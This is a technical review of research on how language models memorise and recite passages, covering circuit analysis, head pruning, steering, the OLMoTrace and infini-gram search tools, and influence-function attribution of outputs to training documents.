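A model may use different parts of its network to start reciting a passage and to continue it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran searched GPT-Neo 125M for both sets of parts. From about 16 million Wikipedia sequences in the Pile, they kept the 4,047 whose 50-token ending the model reproduced perfectly from a 50-token prompt.

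They then shortened each prompt until the output no longer followed the original, using a threshold of 0.3 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences and gives identical text a score of 1. This gave a divergence point, where the model recites the passage if the original's next token is added to the prompt, but departs from it if the model chooses the token itself.

Lasy and colleagues built two sets of prompt pairs from these points:

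- **Starting to recite:** One prompt stops at the divergence point. In an entry on the South Korean fencer Kim Woon-sung, the model would write "who" next, but the original has a full stop. The other prompt is a similar entry about a sprinter, which the model has not memorised but would also continue with a full stop.
- **Continuing to recite:** Both prompts contain the same text up to the divergence point. One then adds the next word of the original, as in "a Pakistani field", which the model continues with "hockey". The other adds the model's own choice, "politician".

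The researchers treated the model as a graph whose edges carry information between heads, MLPs and the output. Patching each of its roughly 32,500 edges separately would take far too many runs, so they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to estimate the effects:

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂z_v

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of component u on the two prompts, z_v is the input to component v, and x and x′ are the prompts' embeddings. L is the quantity to explain, such as the logit of the memorised token. The sum averages the gradient over m = 5 steps between x and x′.

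They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring edges, or circuit, with a faithfulness of at least 85%, meaning that patching those edges alone has at least 85% of the effect of switching the whole model from one prompt to the other. The table gives the smallest circuit for each task.

| Effect of the patch | Edges | Share of all edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model start reciting | 141 | 0.43% | 0.95 |
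| Stop the model from starting | 1,923 | 5.92% | 0.94 |
| Make the model stop reciting | 14 | 0.04% | 0.98 |
| Return the model to the recitation | 14 | 0.04% | 1.00 |

Random sets of edges had near-zero faithfulness. Lasy and colleagues considered circuits with at least 5% of the edges too noisy to test further. This excluded every circuit they found for stopping a recitation before it starts.

The 141-edge starting circuit also controlled continuation. Patching it reduced the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to about 13%, as much as switching the whole prompt did. The continuation circuits worked less well on the starting task, where the 14-edge circuit had a faithfulness of 0.41 and a larger one with 141 edges reached 0.73. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that can start a recitation can also sustain it, but that continuation circuits cannot start one.

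The prompt pairs make this conclusion less secure. In the starting task, the activations that produce the memorised token come from a passage that the model has not memorised. The circuit may therefore determine whether "who" or a full stop comes next in any short biography, without retrieving a particular entry. In the continuation task, the prompts differ only in their last word, so 14 edges might be enough because they only have to carry that word's identity. Many of the printed examples are also formulaic entries about athletes, which a model can partly complete by following the template.

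Other checks support the same conclusion. When Lasy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from the paired prompt, the circuits performed poorly. Patching the circuits also blocked recitation of other kinds of text, but mostly failed to cause it. On GitHub code, patching the starting circuit to block recitation cut accuracy on memorised tokens from 77.6% to 9.3%. In the reverse direction, where accuracy started at 9.9%, neither circuit raised it above 12.8%. They suggest that the blocking circuits may simply promote other tokens.

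### Removing attention heads

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* tests the effect of removing many attention heads at once. Its authors, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, did not look for heads involved in memorisation. They looked for heads that a model could do without when predicting WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave each head a switch and trained the switches, but not the model, to minimise

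max(0, L_switched − L_original − log r) + λ Σ σ(α_h)

The first term penalises any increase in the loss beyond the allowed ratio r, which is set to 1. The second term penalises each head that stays on. Here, α_h is the setting of head h's switch, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

This procedure removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, and the number of sequences the model recited from a 16-token prompt fell from 5,590 to 315. The table gives the results for 32-token prompts, with a control in which the researchers removed the same number of heads at random. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower values are better.

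| Model | Heads removed | WikiText perplexity | Recited sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2 XL | 729 unneeded | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2 XL | 729 random | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia 2.8B | None | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 unneeded | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 random | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia 6.9B | None | 6.90 | 20,000 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 unneeded | 6.73 | 3,500 |
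| Pythia 6.9B | 374 random | 17.20 | 4,751 |

Removing random heads suppressed recitation about as well as removing targeted ones, but it badly damaged the models' predictions. The Pythia results are better evidence for this than the GPT-2 XL results, because the paper prints the same random-removal counts for GPT-2 XL in two tests that removed different numbers of heads. Choosing the heads carefully therefore preserved the model's general ability but did little to show where the memorised text was. Removing a different set of heads, chosen with the LAMBADA benchmark, also reduced recitation in all three models.

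The study includes only sequences that the intact models recited exactly, so changing a model could only lower the count. The smaller model's perplexity improved, but the switches were trained on a separate part of WikiText, so the model may have become better suited to such articles without becoming a better language model in general.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that many heads normally concentrate on the same positions in memorised text and together produce very confident predictions. In Pythia 2.8B, the average gap between the two highest logits was 8.79 on memorised sequences and 2.01 on others. A gap of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the runner-up. After the removal, the gaps fell to 3.60 and 1.86.

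Attention heads also put more than 95% of their attention on a single position more often in memorised text than in other text, and removing heads narrowed this difference. But Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe this evidence as correlational. They did not test whether concentrated attention causes the confident predictions, or compare memorised sequences with other, equally predictable sequences.

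### Directions in the weights

A passage could also be stored as a pattern across many weights that does not correspond to any particular head or neuron. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks for such patterns in OLMo 2 7B. Curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research had linked memorised examples to high curvature, because a small change to the weights can spoil a memorised prediction.

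Merullo and colleagues argue that this reverses when the curvature is averaged over many passages. As an invented example, suppose that each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the others' directions. The average curvature in each of those directions is 0.1. If every passage also has a curvature of 1 in a shared direction, the average there is 1. Averaging therefore makes the directions used by a single passage look flat compared with shared ones.

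To estimate the average curvature, the researchers recorded the inputs and output gradients of the MLP weight matrices over about 20 million tokens. They then rewrote each matrix W in terms of the main directions of variation in those inputs and gradients:

C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j, with curvature λ_i μ_j

Here v_j is an input direction, u_i is a gradient direction, and μ_j and λ_i measure how much the data vary along v_j and u_i. Setting C_ij to zero for the pairs with the lowest curvature removes those pairs of directions from the matrix. The method needs no list of memorised passages.

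At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the top 10% responded 26% more strongly to other text. Memorised and other text therefore activate most of the same directions, but to different degrees.

Removing the flat directions reduced recitation, even of passages the researchers had not targeted. It also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but not at logical reasoning or answering questions from a supplied text. Merullo and colleagues infer that arithmetic and factual recall also rely on specialised directions, which means that the flat directions do not only store passages.

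### Steering the activations

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the residual stream or another activation while the model runs. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, for the opening lines of 40 well-known books, including *The Great Gatsby*. They changed the activations according to

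a_steered = a + αβv

where v is the direction of one interpretable feature, α is its maximum observed activation, and β sets the strength. In 100 runs, they chose the feature, the strength and one of three layers at random.

When β was above 50 or below −50, the overlap with the true opening lines fell considerably in all three layers. No particular feature explained the drop, and Suri and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently strong disturbance reduces recitation. Some steered outputs were hardly usable. A feature for distressing situations made the model repeat words such as "pain" and "things", and one for Shakespeare quotations made it write mock-Elizabethan prose. With another feature, the model stopped reciting but clearly still had information about the book, since it kept a proud Mr. Dursley at number four, Privet Drive, and invented only the rest of the sentence.

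Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, apply a correction only at selected tokens. To calibrate it, they compare the model with a reference model that has seen the memorised text less often:

ω_t = log P_model(x_t) − log P_reference(x_t)

ω is close to zero at "is" if both models predict that word after "Alice's phone number", but it is large at the digits if only one model has learned the number. In 12 combinations of models and datasets, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of all the positive differences.

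Zhang, Shang and Li tested whether ω identifies the tokens that a model predicts better because a passage was in its training data. Values of ω from a pair of Pythia 2.8B models identified such tokens in Pythia 6.9B with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own confidence scored 0.48. But a high ω at a single token can reflect legitimate learning, so the researchers do not treat it as proof of memorisation.

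The method uses the tokens with high ω to derive a direction u that detects similar internal states and a direction v that changes the prediction. While the model runs, the method subtracts a correction along v only if the response to u exceeds a threshold. With this correction, Pythia 6.9B recited 7.0% of test sequences instead of 89.3%, but its perplexity rose from 19.46 to 29.15. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correction reduced the reproduction of personal records from 77% to 1% for records with three copies in the training data, but only from 100% to 84% for records with eight copies.

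The experiments show that recall depends more on some tokens than on others, but they do not show that u or v holds the passage. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their method does not establish that memorised and generalised computation are separate.

### Why suppressing recall does not locate it

Because token probabilities multiply, even slight damage can stop exact recitation. If the damage left each correct token with a probability of 95%, the model would reproduce a 50-token ending exactly about 8% of the time. Exact matches can therefore fall sharply even if the weights still hold most of the passage.

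Huang and colleagues showed this with methods for removing memorised text from GPT-Neo 125M. They tested each method on the prompt used to remove the passage, on prompts that started or ended at a different place, and on prompts with words replaced by similar ones. The table gives the average number of tokens, out of 50, that still matched.

| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
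|---|---|---|---|
| Training all weights to make the passage unlikely | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Training only the weights with the largest gradients | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Switching off selected neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With altered prompts, the share of passages that the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56% for the two methods that retrain weights. This somewhat exaggerates the recovery, because the result for altered prompts is the best of many attempts, and some shifted prompts include up to 20 tokens of the ending. But a model could not reliably recite a long passage if its weights no longer held it. Altered prompts were less effective at recovering passages when neurons were switched off, although the model then often produced repetitive text.

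An intervention can also prevent a model from recalling a passage without changing the stored information. For example, the model may need to attend to "careless" and "Daisy" to recall the *Gatsby* sentence. If removing the heads that attend to those words prevents the recall, this does not show that the heads store "money". The same heads may help with many other predictions.

An intervention would be stronger evidence if it stopped a model from reproducing one passage under many different prompts but left equally predictable text intact, including other memorised passages. It would also help to show that the identified part can restore the passage in a model that was not trained on it. Huang and colleagues came closest to this by patching between models, but they could restore only a token or two.

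### Localised or distributed?

Current evidence suggests that recall of long passages is spread across many parts of the model. The neurons that Chang and colleagues identified affect several passages, GPT-2 XL can lose more than half of its attention heads, and a model can recite much of a passage using weights that never learned from it. Some parts still matter more than others, particularly in the low layers.

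However, the importance of those layers is not settled. *Guess or Recall?* notes a conflict with a 2025 study by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, who reduced verbatim recall by switching off attention in the highest layers while preserving the model's performance. Both results could be correct without either showing where the text is stored, because interventions easily disrupt exact recitation.

Lasy and colleagues propose a compromise in which a small circuit triggers recall and the stored text is spread through the rest of the model. This could explain why they found recitation easy to stop, whereas Stoehr and colleagues found memorised passages hard to alter. The proposal remains a hypothesis, since both studies used the same small model and neither tested its two parts together. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) instead examines how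 memorisation develops during training.

Attribution graphs could in principle trace recall through features as well as heads and neurons. But each graph explains a single output token, so a 50-token recitation would need 50 graphs. Researchers would then have to work out which features persist from one token to the next and which only predict ordinary English.

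## Does the passage appear in the training data?

Studies of heads, neurons and weights look for where a model stores a passage but do not show which text it learned the passage from. Text matching searches the training data for strings that also occur in the output. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does this for the institute's own open models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first system to match a model's output against trillions of tokens of training data in real time.

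### Sorting a corpus in advance

Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses infini-gram, a search engine that sorts the training data beforehand into a suffix array. A suffix here is all the text from a given position to the end of the corpus.

Suppose the whole corpus is "into their money or their vast carelessness". It has seven suffixes, one starting at each word. The suffix array lists their starting positions in alphabetical order of the suffixes:

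| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | carelessness |
| 2 | 1 | into their money or their vast carelessness |
| 3 | 3 | money or their vast carelessness |
| 4 | 4 | or their vast carelessness |
| 5 | 2 | their money or their vast carelessness |
| 6 | 5 | their vast carelessness |
| 7 | 6 | vast carelessness |

Suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other. To count "their", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it. Here those are rows 5 and 6, so the word occurs twice. The program finds these rows by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 steps even with a trillion rows.

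*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index that stores each token in two bytes and each starting position in five, for a total of seven bytes per token. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine. Counting a string of any length in that corpus then took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

### From the answer to the highlighted spans

OLMoTrace takes a model's finished answer and looks for spans, or unbroken runs of tokens, that meet three conditions:

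- The span occurs word for word somewhere in the training data.
- It has no full stop or line break except at its end, and does not begin or end partway through a word.
- It is maximal, meaning that it is not part of a longer span that meets the other two conditions.

An answer of 450 tokens has about 100,000 possible spans. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account by the project's technical lead, estimates that checking them all would take 20 minutes. OLMoTrace needs only one main search per token because the sorted order also reveals partial matches. Suppose the answer contains "their vast fortune". The toy corpus does not contain this phrase, but it would fall alphabetically between rows 6 and 7, so one of those two suffixes must share the most opening words with it. Row 6 shares "their vast" and row 7 shares nothing, so the longest match starting at "their"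 is "their vast". OLMoTrace runs this search from every position in parallel, then discards any match that lies inside another.

Many of the remaining spans are commonplace, so the next step filters them. OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span:

score(span) = P(t₁) × P(t₂) × … × P(t_n)

Here P(t) is the share of all tokens in the training data that are token t. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring spans, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long or contain rare words. If "the" made up 5% of all tokens and "broom" one in a million, a single "broom" would lower the score more than four uses of "the". During development, Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest spans, but this retrieved less relevant documents. The score does not depend on how often the whole span occurs, so a quotation's fame does not affect whether it is kept.

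For each span it keeps, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten excerpts from the training data, chosen at random if there are more than ten matches. It then merges overlapping spans into a single highlight, and excerpts from the same document into a single entry. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, points out that a merged highlight may not appear in full in any single document. For example, one document may contain the first half of a sentence and another the second half.

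The last step ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search score that gives more weight to rare words. The search query combines the user's prompt and the model's answer, so documents on the same topic rank higher. This helps because a matching span can come from an unrelated text. For example, the last five words of "Celine Dion has been involved in philanthropy" may match a document about someone else. OLMoTrace sorts the documents into high, medium and low relevance, and colours each highlight by the relevance level of its most relevant document.

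### Speed, coverage and relevance

OLMoTrace searches all the data from every stage of OLMo 2 32B Instruct's training, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, it took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the spans and retrieve the excerpts.

A human expert rated the top five documents for each of these conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the judge, since its ratings mostly agreed with the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73), and adjusted the settings to raise the ratings it gave. With the final settings, GPT-4o rated 63.3% of the first documents and 55.1% of the top five as relevant (a score of 2 or 3). These figures may be somewhat too high because the same judge guided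 the tuning. They also don't show whether the model learned the words from a document, since the ratings measure only whether it is on the right topic.

OLMoTrace launched in April 2025 with support for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. That November, Ai2 announced in *Olmo 3* (2025) that OLMoTrace also worked with the Olmo 3 models, whose main training mix has 5.9 trillion tokens. The December announcement of Olmo 3.1 does not mention OLMoTrace. Ai2's news items from August to November 2026 report no further extension, so Olmo 3 is the latest family with confirmed support.

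Researchers can also run their own queries through infini-gram's public search service. In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* listed the three launch models' training data and several other open collections, including the Pile, but not Olmo 3's training data.

### Smaller indexes

A suffix array is much larger than the text it indexes. Common Crawl, the public web archive that most training collections draw from, contains about a petabyte of text, and *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* estimates that storing a suffix array for it would cost $560,000 a month.

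*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the storage with a compressed structure called an FM-index. The index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. It replaces the text with a list of the character before each suffix, in the sorted order of the suffixes. For the toy corpus, with words in place of characters, this list would be "vast", a marker for the start of the text, "their", "money", "into", "or" and "their". A program can rebuild the text backwards from the list and so work out the missing entries. The list also compresses well because it groups repeated characters together.

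The resulting index is 44% of the size of the text, or about 7% of the size of a conventional suffix array index. The saving over infini-gram is smaller because infini-gram already saves space by storing tokens instead of characters. For DCLM, a collection of 2.9 billion web documents, infini-gram's *Python Package* lists an index of 33 tebibytes (about 36 terabytes). The infini-gram mini index takes 7.5 terabytes, not counting document metadata. But searches are slower, and counting a 1,000-character string in DCLM takes about 25 seconds.

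By July 2026, infini-gram mini's API endpoint covered about 83 terabytes of text, including seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. A match in one of these snapshots shows that a passage was on the web, but not that a particular model was trained on it.

### Why a search can miss the source

An exact search finds a passage only if every token is the same. If a model writes the *Gatsby* sentence with a comma instead of the dash after "Daisy", or leaves out "vast", the search finds the stretches on either side of the change but not the whole sentence. If a plain-text edition of the novel breaks the sentence across several lines, the search may find blogs that quote it in full but miss the book.

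Tokenization can also hide a match. Infini-gram matches only whole tokens, so a search for "a" counts the token for that word and not every letter "a". A word may have a different token after a quotation mark than after a space. Infini-gram mini avoids this by matching characters, but it is still case-sensitive.

A researcher who suspects a small change in the passage can search for the text on either side of it. Infini-gram can search for two strings that occur near each other, by default within 100 tokens. A search for "smashed up things and creatures" and "whatever it was that kept them together" would find the *Gatsby* sentence even if the words between them had changed.

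Newer software automates part of this. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that allows for substituted, inserted and deleted words. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of test searches for queries of up to ten tokens finished within 0.28 seconds. In a search for test questions that had leaked into the corpus, exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and approximate matching flagged 36 more. On inspection, 18 of the 36 were near-copies with changes such as an added comma, 11 were the same problem with different numbers, and 7 were false alarms.

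SoftMatcha 2 does not save storage. Its index for that corpus takes 21.6 terabytes including the text, while infini-gram's takes 9.9 terabytes without the text. SoftMatcha 2 also cannot match "U.S." with "United States", because it compares texts word by word.

Exact search can miss a translation or thorough rewording of a passage, because it may share no long string with the original. A failed search therefore shows only that the index does not contain that exact sequence of tokens. The model may still have learned the passage from a slightly different copy or from several partial ones, and models can sometimes complete passages that researchers have removed from their training data.

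### Three spans in one answer

Suppose a user asks OLMo 2 32B Instruct about wealth in *The Great Gatsby*, and the answer is 300 tokens long. OLMoTrace will keep 15 spans. The table shows what might happen to three phrases in the answer, using invented match counts.

| Phrase in the answer | Matching documents | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "wealth in East Egg works like a broom held by servants" | 2 | Highlighted, with both documents listed |
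| "at the end of the novel" | 8,000 | Filtered out |
| The "careless people" sentence | 900 | Highlighted, with ten of the documents listed |

The stock phrase has too many common words to pass the filter. Phrases with thousands of matches seldom reach the filter as separate spans, because OLMoTrace extends every match as far as it can. Liu and colleagues found that most maximal spans occur at most ten times.

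The eleven-word span is the most informative of the three. It combines unusual words in an unusual way, so the model is unlikely to have produced it by chance, and there are only two candidate sources. But if one is a student essay and the other is a copy of it on another website, the search cannot show which one the model learned the span from, or whether both were necessary.

The quotation appears in too many documents for OLMoTrace to find the original reliably. If three of the 900 documents are copies of the novel, there is only about a 3% chance that any of them will be among the ten that OLMoTrace picks at random. Even if one is, BM25 will probably rank an essay about wealth in *Gatsby* above it, because the essay has more words in common with the question and the answer than the last pages of the novel do. The first document is the one in the sample that most resembles the conversation,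 and it may be neither the original nor the document from which the model learned the sentence. A researcher looking for the original would do better to retrieve all 900 matches through infini-gram and compare their dates and sources.

### What a match shows about cause

Liu and colleagues illustrate OLMoTrace with three case studies. In the first, the model generates the claim that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data, usually with a link to the original web page, so the user can judge whether the source is reliable. Multiple matching pages may not be independent confirmations, since websites often copy from one another.

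The second case is a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien that contains the phrase "I'm going on an adventure". OLMoTrace matches the phrase to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The line is also in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction is probably not its original source, and the model could have learned it from many other pages about the film.

In the third case, the model solves a mathematics competition problem, and its calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 items from 10 appears word for word in the data from the last stage of training. Liu suggests that the model could easily have memorised this calculation, but a model that had learned the general formula would write the same line. A better test would be to ask for similar calculations for which the search finds no match. If the model got them right, it would not need a stored copy.

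Liu gives a more persuasive example in the launch post. OLMo 2 13B's responses gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pre-training data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in examples from a later stage of training, and Ai2 removed such dates from the 32B model's data. The examples are a likely cause because the model could not have inferred a wrong date from the facts. To confirm this, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the examples.

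The *OLMoTrace* paper warns users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3 goes further, saying that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". The paper's position is better founded, because OLMoTrace compares texts and never examines the model's weights. It would return the same documents if a person had typed the answer, or if the model had copied the *Gatsby* sentence from the prompt.

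Short matches are weak evidence that a model has reproduced existing text. In *Infini-gram*, Liu and colleagues searched the Pile for pieces of human-written documents, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with them. For the median token, the six tokens before it appeared in the same order somewhere in the Pile. OLMoTrace searches a collection about 13 times as large, so matches of that length must be even more common there.

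A long, distinctive match shows that the passage was in the training data and that the model could have learned it there. Liu and colleagues assume that documents with matching text are also likely to have influenced the output. They did not test this assumption, because they consider that influence functions, which estimate a document's effect from gradients, require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

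## Which training documents made the model write the passage?

Training data attribution starts from the counterfactual question of how likely the passage would be if the model had trained on every document except one.

effect(z) = log P(passage, trained with z) − log P(passage, trained without z)

If leaving out document z lowers the probability of the *Gatsby* ending from 35% to 7%, the effect is log 5, or about 1.6. If the probability stays at 35%, the effect is zero, even if z contains the whole sentence.

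Measuring this directly for every document behind OLMo 2 32B Instruct would take 3.2 billion training runs. An approach that needs fewer runs trains models on random subsets of the data and fits a simple model to the results, much as ContextCite does with the sentences of a prompt. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even this takes hundreds of runs. Most methods therefore estimate the effect from a single trained model.

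### The influence-function estimate

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and researchers first applied them to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive the estimate for language models. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N documents:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i L(z_i, θ)

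L is the model's prediction error on a document. At the minimum, the gradient of J is zero, since otherwise a small step could lower the loss further. Now suppose that document z counts slightly more than the others, with an extra weight ε. The minimum moves to a point where

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

After a small move Δθ, the gradient of J is no longer zero but about H Δθ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Putting H Δθ into the equation and solving for the move gives

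Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The last step turns this move into a change in f, the log probability of the passage:

Δf ≈ −ε ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Setting ε to 1/N adds another copy of z, and setting it to −1/N removes z. The two estimates have the same size and opposite signs.

The formula compares the direction in which training on z moves the weights, −∇L(z), with the direction that makes the passage more likely, ∇f. If the two agree, z supports the passage. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. With it, z moves the weights less in directions where the average loss curves sharply than where it is nearly flat, because a move in a sharply curved direction would raise the loss on the other documents more.

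For example, suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training documents, with ∇f = 3, ∇L(z) = −4 and H = 2. Adding a copy of z changes the log probability by −(1/1,000) × 3 × (−4) / 2, or 0.006. If the curvature H were 0.2, the change would be ten times as large.

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. The derivation's assumptions also fail, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many sets of weights fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with G + λI. G approximates the Hessian but has no negative curvature, and the small constant λ guarantees that the inverse exists. Their method, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of G from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

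With these changes, the estimate predicts only how the finished model would shift if someone adjusted it to fit z slightly better while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to their current values. EK-FAC predicted such adjustments about as well as an older, much slower method. Grosse and colleagues did not compare its predictions with the results of retraining, and they expect influence functions to miss changes such as the formation of a new circuit during training.

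In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in the weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour.

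### Influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million. Their test outputs were mostly replies from an AI assistant and short factual completions. An influence of 1 means one more copy of a training sequence would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. Influences above 0.1 were rare, and in the eight cases they plotted, no sequence reached 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the output.

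They conclude that the model learned these outputs from many documents together. That is plausible for an assistant's reply, but the same scores would be weaker evidence about a recited passage. Raising a passage's probability from one in a million to 35% raises its log probability by 12.8, and a single document could have produced most of that increase early in training. By the end, small changes to the weights may barely affect the passage's probability, because gradients shrink as the model nears certainty. A document that mattered a great deal could therefore have a low influence score at the final weights. The search also covered only part of the training data, so it may have missed more influential sequences.

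### Gradient tracing and representation similarity

Gradient tracing avoids the Hessian by following the training run. When a model takes one training step on document z with a learning rate of η, the weights move by −η∇L(z). To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on the passage q by η∇L(q) · ∇L(z). Nobody can store every step, so the method adds up the same product at the saved checkpoints:

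score(z) = Σ_s η_s ∇L(q, θ_s) · ∇L(z, θ_s)

The sum includes early checkpoints, when the model had not yet learned the passage and the passage's gradients were still large. This matters for memorised text, whose gradients may be tiny by the end of training. But the score describes what a step on z would have done at each checkpoint, and z may have appeared in training at a quite different time. Many later methods use only the final checkpoint to save computation, so they lose the benefit of the early ones.

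Representation similarity takes even less compute and needs no gradients. It runs the passage and the document through the model, takes the hidden state at the last token of each, and measures the angle between the two states. It assumes that documents the model represents similarly to the passage also influenced the output, but the calculation doesn't test this.

### Stating a fact and influencing its prediction

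A document can support a model's output without having had much effect on that output. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured support and effect separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web collection of 160 billion tokens, and searched all 365 million passages in the collection for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

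TrackStar compares the gradient of the fact with the gradient of each passage. It first rescales the gradients so that a few very active weights do not dominate, compresses each to 65,536 numbers, and downweights components that all the questions share. It then divides each gradient by its length, so that the score depends only on their directions. Without this last step, long and irrelevant passages rank highest because their gradients are large. With it, the score can rank documents but no longer estimates how much the probability would change. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes.

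Chang and colleagues measured support with the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. They measured influence with what they call a tail-patch test. They gave the finished model one more training step on a single retrieved passage, recorded the rise in the fact's probability, and averaged that rise over the top ten passages. The table also includes BM25, which is the keyword score that OLMoTrace uses, and Gecko, which is a model that compares texts by meaning.

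| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Stating passage in top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Same, divided by length | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability the model gave the fact about two and a half times as much. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, training on the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised its probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

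Some of the influential passages reinforced a guess. When the model was asked in which city Alemayehu Shumye died, the top result was about a different man named Alemayehu, and the model may have inferred Addis Ababa from the name. Other influential passages had little visible connection to the question. Passages that state the fact were less frequent among the top results for very common facts, possibly because the model had learned those facts early and their gradients had shrunk. As models grew and trained for longer, the most influential passages aligned more closely with those that support the fact, though still not completely.

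The tail-patch test favours gradient methods because it measures the effect of one training step at the final weights, which is close to what a gradient product at those weights predicts. It also measures the effect of adding a passage, whereas the counterfactual question is what would happen if one were left out. The result shows that support and influence differ, but retraining is a better test of which documents mattered.

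### DATE-LM and the problem of shared words

Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM to compare attribution methods on the same tasks and models. One task is to trace facts to their sources. In earlier benchmarks, the documents labelled as correct sources shared many words with the question, so a keyword search could find them without any information about the model.

DATE-LM breaks this link with false facts. It uses 20 pairs of names or terms and, in half of the training examples for each pair, replaces the right answer with a wrong one. One example places the origin of caciocavallo cheese in Canada instead of Italy. After training on such examples, a model may also complete "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". The attribution method then has to find the altered examples among 5,473 examples. They share the false answer with the output but little other wording, and true statements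 about Canada also contain the word "Canada".

The researchers also removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered answer, retrained the model, and counted how often it still gave the false answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Recall is the share of correct sources that appear in the top 50 results. LESS is a gradient method that adjusts for the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

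| Method | Recall, older benchmark | Recall, false facts | False answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 86.6% | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 37.0% | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Gradient product | 1.3% | 22.6% | 32.5% |
| Gradient product, divided by length | 25.7% | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 3.6% | 49.1% | 23.0% |

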